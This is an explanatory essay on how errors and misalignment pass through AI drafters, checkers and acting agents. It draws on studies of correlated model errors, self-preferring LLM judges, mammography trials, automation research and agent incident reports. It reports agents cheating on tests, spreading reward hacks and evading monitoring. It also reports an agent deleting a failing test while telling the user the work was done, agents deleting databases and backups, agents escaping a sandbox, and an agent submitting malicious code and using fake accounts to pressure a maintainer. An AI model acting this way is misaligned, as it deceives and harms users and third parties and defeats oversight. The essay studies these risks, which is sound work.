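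The company could hardly learn β from its own losses. With 200 faults a year, both checks would miss the same fault about once every 50 years if they were independent, or once every four and a half years if β were 10%. Planting 1,000 fake faults would not settle the question either, because both checks would miss an average of 0.1 of them in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when programs must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written ones fail independently.

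### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of that assumption concerns *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Some aircraft and railway systems already ran two separately written programs at the time.

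Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

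Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so a shared background at one university does not explain the overlap. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

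About half of the faults involved two or more programs. This may be because ordinary testing removes slips that only one person makes but leaves misconceptions that many people share. If so, testing both a drafter and a checker beforehand would make each more accurate, but they would share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

A second program would still have been useful. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 tests per million, and that two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13, compared with 0.4 if their failures had been independent. The second program was therefore right on roughly 98% of the tests where the first was wrong.

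Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. They cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and the programs they used were small. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing some of them of describing it inaccurately.

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the approach again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). It is harder to argue that the versions are independent when one model writes them all, or when different models have learned from much the same text.

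### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

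These percentages apply only to questions that both models get wrong. Suppose the checker works out its own answer and passes the draft if the two match. It then misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the drafter. If it is wrong on half of the questions the drafter gets wrong, and their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, it misses 30% of the drafter's errors.

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of checking by grading the other models against one model's answers. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A checker weaker than the drafter can therefore produce many false alarms, and the clerk may start to ignore it when the drafter improves.

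Different models can also raise the same false alarms. In a simulation with real CVs, each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error, but a good applicant whom one model undervalues is likely to fare badly with others too.

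Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. This matters because two good models agree most of the time just by being right. They started from an existing formula:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose the drafter and the checker are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, then k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%, so the checker is wrong on 55% of the drafter's mistakes. The measure that Goel and colleagues built on this formula also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement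 and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

In one study, nine models judged whether the written answers of 39 models were correct, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models are both more similar to a good judge and more often right. But the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

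### Do more capable models err more alike?

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for company and other shared features. Their regression on the 71 models implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. The effect was smaller, around 5 percentage points, in the larger dataset.

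Choosing a checker from another company may therefore help less than hoped. Sharing a company added only about 2 points to the rate of identical wrong answers among the 71 models, while sharing both a company and a basic design added about 14 among the 349 models.

The trend has other possible explanations. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are scored as making the same mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Harder questions could also produce more similar errors, but Goel and colleagues found that difficulty had only a slight effect. Both studies date from 2025 and rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how strongly the pattern holds when the best models of late 2026 do office work.

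Two models can share a larger fraction of their errors and still let fewer through. Suppose two older models, a drafter and a checker, are each wrong on 20% of cases, and when one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time. Both are wrong on 10% of cases. If two newer models are each wrong on 5% of cases but share 80% of their errors, both are wrong on only 4%. The newer pair is safer overall, but the checker now removes a fifth of the drafter's errors instead of half. A company that moved to the newer models and assumed the checker still removed half the errors would expect 2.5% of cases to be wrong after checking, but would get 4%.

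### Models that favour their own work

A model used as a judge may also favour its own writing, which researchers call *self-preference*. This is closer to an alignment failure than a shared factual mistake is, because the model consistently favours something the user did not ask for.

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge that prefers its own answer may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Removing the grading criteria did not weaken the effect.

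Hiding the author's name did not work as a safeguard there. The bias was about 8% smaller when the judges knew which model had written each answer. Names can matter in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the verdict in either direction.

Self-preference varies greatly between models. *UDA* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above a baseline based on other judges. A company needs to test its own checker because an average across models could be far off.

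The causes of this bias are still uncertain. Earlier work discussed in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) suggests that a model's ability to recognise its own output contributes to it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce the bias by changing the style of the answers and the data used in later training. A judge may also rate text more highly when it would have been likely to produce that text itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this by recording how probable each answer is under the judging model. Its judges never score their own answers, so any bias it finds is towards related models.

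A model's bias toward its own output should matter little when it checks an account number, but more when it reviews a long financial assessment, where a familiar style of argument may seem more convincing. Using a closely related model as the checker instead might not remove this bias.

### What breast screening measured

Large breast screening trials have tested AI in several checking roles, and they show how the results of a check depend on who else looks at the case. The AI systems score images for signs of cancer, and the trials measured their accuracy. The trials did not test alignment, such as whether the systems favour anyone's interests or behave differently when unobserved.

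Many European programmes have two radiologists read each scan independently. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the model gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, which determined whether a second radiologist read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

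*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

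To count the cancers that screening missed, the researchers followed the women and recorded *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

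Most of the gain in the detection percentage comes from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and little comes from fewer cancers being found afterwards. If some of the extra cancers would never have made the women ill (overdiagnosis), the percentage overstates the benefit. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), considers overdiagnosis unlikely to be the main explanation for the extra cancers, because most of them were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out.

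Other studies gave the AI a more independent role. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists alone. This keeps the AI from influencing the first readings, but it saves no reading time. Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that a Dutch-led team found one radiologist plus AI detected more cancers than two radiologists.

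Seeing the AI's result can affect a radiologist's own reading. Sánchez's review describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. These experiments were smaller than the screening trials, and some were simulations. They suggest that showing radiologists the result can make their check less independent of the AI's.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further and let the AI clear low-risk scans by itself. No radiologist read about two-thirds of the scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency, reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, so the study could not show that the recall rate was no worse. Radiologists no longer check the scans the AI clears, so it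 could miss cancers there that they would have caught. The overall detection rate could still rise if radiologists found enough extra cancers in the remaining scans.

Two retrospective studies estimate the number of such misses. In the French study, an AI tool rated 77% of the scans as low-risk, and that group included only one of the 12 extra cancers found by the second reading. Skipping the second reading for those scans would have saved most of the work and missed that one cancer. In Norway, a similar plan could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026). Neither estimate can include cancers that both the readers and the AI overlooked, unless the researchers also follow the women afterwards.

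*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* comes closer to measuring shared misses. It tested two versions of one AI system on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0%. The upgrade improved the AI on cancers radiologists already caught, but not on those they had missed. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no reader could have found them all. Flagging nearly half of them would still be valuable if radiologists then recognised the cancer.

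The UK is about to test AI as a replacement for the second reader. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* reported in November 2026 that the EDITH trial would soon start recruiting. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) gives its planned size as 700,000 women at 30 sites. At the Swedish rate, a trial that large would include more than 1,000 interval cancers, enough to measure much more precisely how often a radiologist and an AI miss the same cancer.

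## What happens when the model acts?

When the model acts, nobody approves individual payments before the money leaves. Even a careless clerk reviewing the model's drafts could stop a wrong payment before the company lost any money. Without that review, a wrong payment goes through unless a rule written in advance blocks it, and the company gets the money back only if someone notices in time.

When the model acts, its errors also take effect faster. At five seconds per invoice, it finishes a day's 400 invoices in 33 minutes, so a wrong instruction at 9 a.m. has affected every payment that day by 10 a.m.

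The work also becomes a chain of steps. Paying one invoice may take 20 steps, from opening the email to filing the receipt. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an alignment failure, and the failures are independent, about 2% of invoices will involve at least one failure. Later steps also build on earlier ones. If the model writes a fraudster's account number into the supplier file, it will send the next payments there too, and the monthly reconciliation will show nothing wrong because the payments match the file.

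That failure requires access to the supplier file, and agents often have access to several systems. They may also exceed the access people meant to give them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes agents taking unauthorised actions online in a UK safety evaluation.

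### Failures that spread between agents

Many companies will have several agents that share notes and build on each other's work. Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one of them cheats by passing an automated check without doing the task properly. The 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 20,111 agents built on six leading models.

When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On new problems with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

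The instruction about visible tests encouraged cheating, so the rates may not apply to an office. The differences between groups are more informative because the experiments changed only what the agents saw. They suggest that if an agent in the accounts office records a delivery check it never made, the company should reverse the payment and also remove the false entry from any record that other agents read.

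### Limits, delays and undo

In the earlier calculation, the acting model caused 100 failures a year. Nothing stopped them (f = 1), the company reversed a fifth of them (r = 0.2), and it lost 400,000 euros. The company can reduce that loss without changing the model.

*Permissions* lower the escape share. Suppose 60 of the 100 failures involve a new or changed bank account. If the banking software pays only accounts already in the supplier file, and the clerk correctly refuses the other requests, f falls to 0.4 and the loss to 160,000 euros. This works only if the model can't edit the file, because otherwise it could add the account first.

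A *spending limit* on each payment blocks large wrong payments but lets small ones through. It is easy to evade by splitting a bill into smaller payments, so the company also needs a limit on the total that any one account can receive in a month.

A *delay* gives people time to notice. Let W be the number of days in which the company can still stop or recall a payment, and D the average number of days before anyone would notice a failure. If the chance of noticing is the same every day, the share of failures that somebody notices in time is

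1 − e^(−W/D)

With W = 1 and D = 10, the share is about 10%. Holding each payment for four more days makes W = 5 and raises the share to 39%. Noticing failures in two days instead of ten has the same effect, because the share depends only on the ratio of W to D. A company with 30 days to pay its bills can easily wait the extra four days. But the delay only helps if someone checks the queue, so the company might use the time to ask suppliers to confirm their account numbers.

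Catching failures before the transfer lowers f, while catching them afterwards raises r if the company can undo them. Undoing a change to data requires a copy that the model cannot alter. If the company restores yesterday's supplier file to remove one bad entry, it also loses today's good entries, and it does not recover money already sent to the wrong account.

Isolating a model completely is safer but limits what it can do. Anthropic describes this trade-off for its programming agent, Claude Code. A sandbox prevents dangerous actions by cutting the agent off from other systems, but someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandboxed invoice model could simulate payments but not make them.

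### The person who has to take over

When these limits stop the model, or the company turns it off, a person has to do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate partly because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they did not know how to automate, often watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

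Monitoring a machine and taking over from it both get harder as the machine improves. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice. The machine also tends to fail in unusual situations, when the operator needs more skill than normal. If the company chose the machine because it makes decisions faster or better than people, the operator can't check those decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

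In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, a student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. One group had no automated aid. The aid gave a second group a diagnosis, and a third group a diagnosis and a list of actions. For the fourth group, the aid carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed them.

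All three aids improved students' performance and reduced their workload. Only students using the most automated aid had difficulty returning to manual work. But students' tendency to follow a wrong diagnosis did not depend on how much the aid did. In earlier experiments of this kind, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, usually because they had not checked it properly.

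Even the most automated aid only drafted, in the sense used for the invoice model, because it waited for confirmation. People can therefore start to lose manual skill before a company removes the approval step.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined this experiment with 17 others that compared at least two degrees of automation, defined by Parasuraman and colleagues' stages and levels.

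The experiments measured very different outcomes, such as the time taken to find a fault and the accuracy of a decision, and few reported the size of their effects in a comparable way. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by outcome. Conditions shared an outcome rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

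They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of conditions. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The statistic τ is 1 if every increase in automation goes with a better outcome, and −1 if every increase goes with a worse one. If the second and third of three aids do equally well and both beat the first, τ is 0.816 after adjusting for the tie. For each outcome, the researchers averaged τ over the experiments that measured it.

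| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on, including what the automation is doing. The researchers measured it partly through errors that suggested a person had lost track. All three averages differed significantly from zero in one-sided tests, though the average for situation awareness only barely did (p = 0.049). Subjective workload also tended to fall with more automation, but less consistently.

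The averages show the direction of an effect but not its size. A one-second delay and a one-minute delay receive the same ranks if both are significant. A small experiment is likely to produce ties, and therefore a τ near zero, even if automation has a real effect, yet it counts as much in the average as a large experiment.

The drawbacks seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation.

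But the −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, the space-capsule experiment above, the problems appeared only when the aid also carried out the actions. This result fits a boundary at implementation at least as well as one at selection.

"After a breakdown" here refers only to cases where the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. A misaligned invoice model keeps running and appears to work, so the −0.337 is most relevant once the company has discovered the problem, switched the model off and asked the clerk to process 400 invoices a day.

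### Does the trade-off hold in real work?

Most of the 18 experiments used students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that such results do not support predictions about complex workplaces. They picked out the four experiments without student participants and added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators. These are the values of τ:

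| Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel without relevant expertise | −0.816 | No result | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | No result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No result | No result |
| Nuclear operators | 0 | No result | 1 |

More automation improved routine performance only for the pilots. In the nuclear experiment, more automation was associated with better situation awareness, the opposite of what was predicted.

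Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who defended using automation levels in design. By their account, Kaber agrees with them that the experiments conflict, that human-factors research relies too heavily on artificial tasks, and that models based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems. Kaber still wants to keep the levels because they are handy and designers have nothing better, and calls for more detailed models to improve the predictions. Kaber also cites the engineering society SAE, which adopted levels for driving automation.

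Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a poor model does not become useful just because nothing has replaced it. After decades of inconsistent results, they suspect that the concept of automation levels is wrong and that more detail will not help. They cite several airlines that began with rigid definitions of the levels but abandoned them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a single scale. Nobody at a workshop on automated oil drilling said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

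Their objection is a convincing warning against applying the averages to an accounts office. It does not prove that skilled workers are immune, because only one of the five experiments has a result for performance after a breakdown, and some of the zeros may come from experiments too small to detect a difference.

The pilots' row also omits a relevant result. The pilots in the icing experiment did worse with an inaccurate display than with none. They were professionals in a realistic simulator, and the display kept working while it was wrong, as a misaligned model would.

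### How people supervise agents now

In a newer study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that programmers are letting Claude Code work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The median stayed at about 45 seconds.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% versus 5%. They may have stopped approving every step and watched for trouble instead. Watching works for code, which people can usually restore, but it is riskier for payments, because an interruption may come after the money has been sent.

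Darwin reports that the same study found 80% of actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. But nearly half of all tool use was in software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to test for and reverse, so the averages may be too reassuring for other kinds of work.

People approve nearly all permission requests, but that doesn't show how many dangerous ones they would stop. In a test described by the developer site Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on.

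If the same rates held for the invoice model's 100 failures, the clerk would approve 86 and the classifier would let 11 through. With r = 0.2, the company would lose about 345,000 euros with the clerk and 44,000 with the classifier. The real difference might be smaller, because testers may take less care than people whose own files or money are at risk. The test counts only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how many safe ones the classifier would block.

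A classifier like this now checks actions in Claude Code's default mode for most individual and team users. Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. These criteria are useful because they target actions with the lowest reversal share. But every supplier payment goes outside the company, and a payment to a fraudster can look the same as a valid one. An accounts office would need its checker to consult the supplier's records as well as judge the kind of action.

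*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an independent study, examined 8,600 real programming sessions, some from a public collection and some from the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

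In one session, an agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test that kept failing. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, then told the user that it had converted the tests. A user who read only that final message would not have known that a test was missing. This looks like deliberate misconduct rather than a lapse, because the agent had noted the deletion before leaving it out of the message. The 2% rate can't be compared with the invoice model's one failure per thousand invoices, because a programming session can contain hundreds of actions.

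Agents do not seem to have completely hidden their misbehavior. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach and deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the list can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so it is weak evidence that no agent has ever completely hidden its misbehavior.

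### Deleted data and what people recovered

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said the database could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. The agent may have been mistaken rather than dishonest, but either way the data would have been lost if Lemkin had believed it. A company should not rely on the agent that caused the damage to say whether the damage is permanent.

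Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, wrote in 2026 about a loss that was harder to reverse. Grigorev was using Claude Code to manage the site's cloud servers and asked it to remove some duplicates. The agent was working from an old file that listed the live system, and it deleted that system, including the database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored the data about a day later. The automatic backups gave no protection against the agent because it had permission to delete them along with the data.

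In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to move a user's files into a folder that it had failed to create. Each file overwrote the one before, and the overwritten files were permanently lost. This seems to be incompetence rather than misalignment, since nothing suggests that the agent was aiming to destroy the files, but backups protect against both.

A larger collection gives a rough idea of how often people can repair the damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, and a language model graded their severity. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions. About 41% of all the reports describe no real damage. Of the 2,112 that describe real damage, 65% involve a recoverable loss, 29% a loss that took significant resources to recover from, and 6% irreversible or critical harm.

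Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a misplaced file. On the other hand, the collection leaves out damage that nobody noticed and so nobody repaired. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of the reversal share, though they suggest that most damage people notice and report is repairable.

### How often agents cheat

Models also differ greatly in how likely they are to misbehave when they act. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

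OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Faisal's rates for other models include 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between models may be due to chance. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

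According to Faisal, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. An invoice model would do something similar if it cleared a backlog of unpaid bills by marking disputed ones as settled.

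Other testers define cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Under that definition, deleting the other team's file might not count if the instructions never mentioned other teams. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the language model that looks for cheating may miss some cases. A company comparing figures from different testers should check what each one counted.

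A model that rarely cheats can still be vulnerable to *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Gray Swan tests for this too, and Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, although they cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For an agent that reads emails from strangers and can send money, vulnerability to prompt injection could matter as much as cheating, since a fraudster could hide an instruction to pay in an invoice.

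## Does the model fail equally often in every position?

The invoice calculation assumed a failure rate of one in a thousand whether the model advised, drafted or acted. A company makes the same assumption if it tests a model by asking it questions and then lets it pay suppliers. If the model fails three times as often when it pays invoices as when it answers questions about them, the acting model's failures cost 1.2 million euros a year instead of 400,000.

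### An attack on a real software project

The clearest evidence of such a gap comes from a cybersecurity exercise that AISI gave seven models in July 2026. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

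In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the models to leave people on the internet alone, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that the model could not succeed within the rules. But an agent also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

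### The same facts, asked about and acted on

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software regularly replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise.

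From there, the researchers either let the model carry on with its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. When asked, with about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better than the facts, but Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

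Answering the question is close to advising, and carrying on with the task is acting. The model and the information were the same, so the difference in behaviour must come from what the model was doing. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed the same gap, and the exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. However, the size of the gap depends on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

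Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it sometimes cited the date being 2026, although it really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason and found that all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its tasks. They had no access to details of that training, so this is a hypothesis.

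Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that this reflects a kind of "momentum".

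This may explain why the facts AISI added made so little difference. AISI added them when the model was about to submit the code, after it had already chosen its plan.

An invoice model might similarly answer yes when asked whether a supplier's new account looks suspicious, but pay that account at step 15 of a 20-step payment because everything so far has led towards paying. The company could therefore ask a fresh copy of the model the same question before the money leaves. The copy should see the invoice and the supplier's file, but not the first copy's reasoning. In a separate incident, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

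### Did newer models improve?

The AISI team also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack somebody outside its assigned exercise, and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
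| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it expected to fail, so its rate could rise in a position where attacking is easier. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because a length limit cut most of its runs short.

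A measured rate of zero also does not rule out rare failures. If a model never fails in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. For Opus 5.5, which had 300 runs, that limit is 1%, or ten times the failure rate of the invoice model. The real limit is somewhat higher because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios and so were not fully independent.

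The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did much better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

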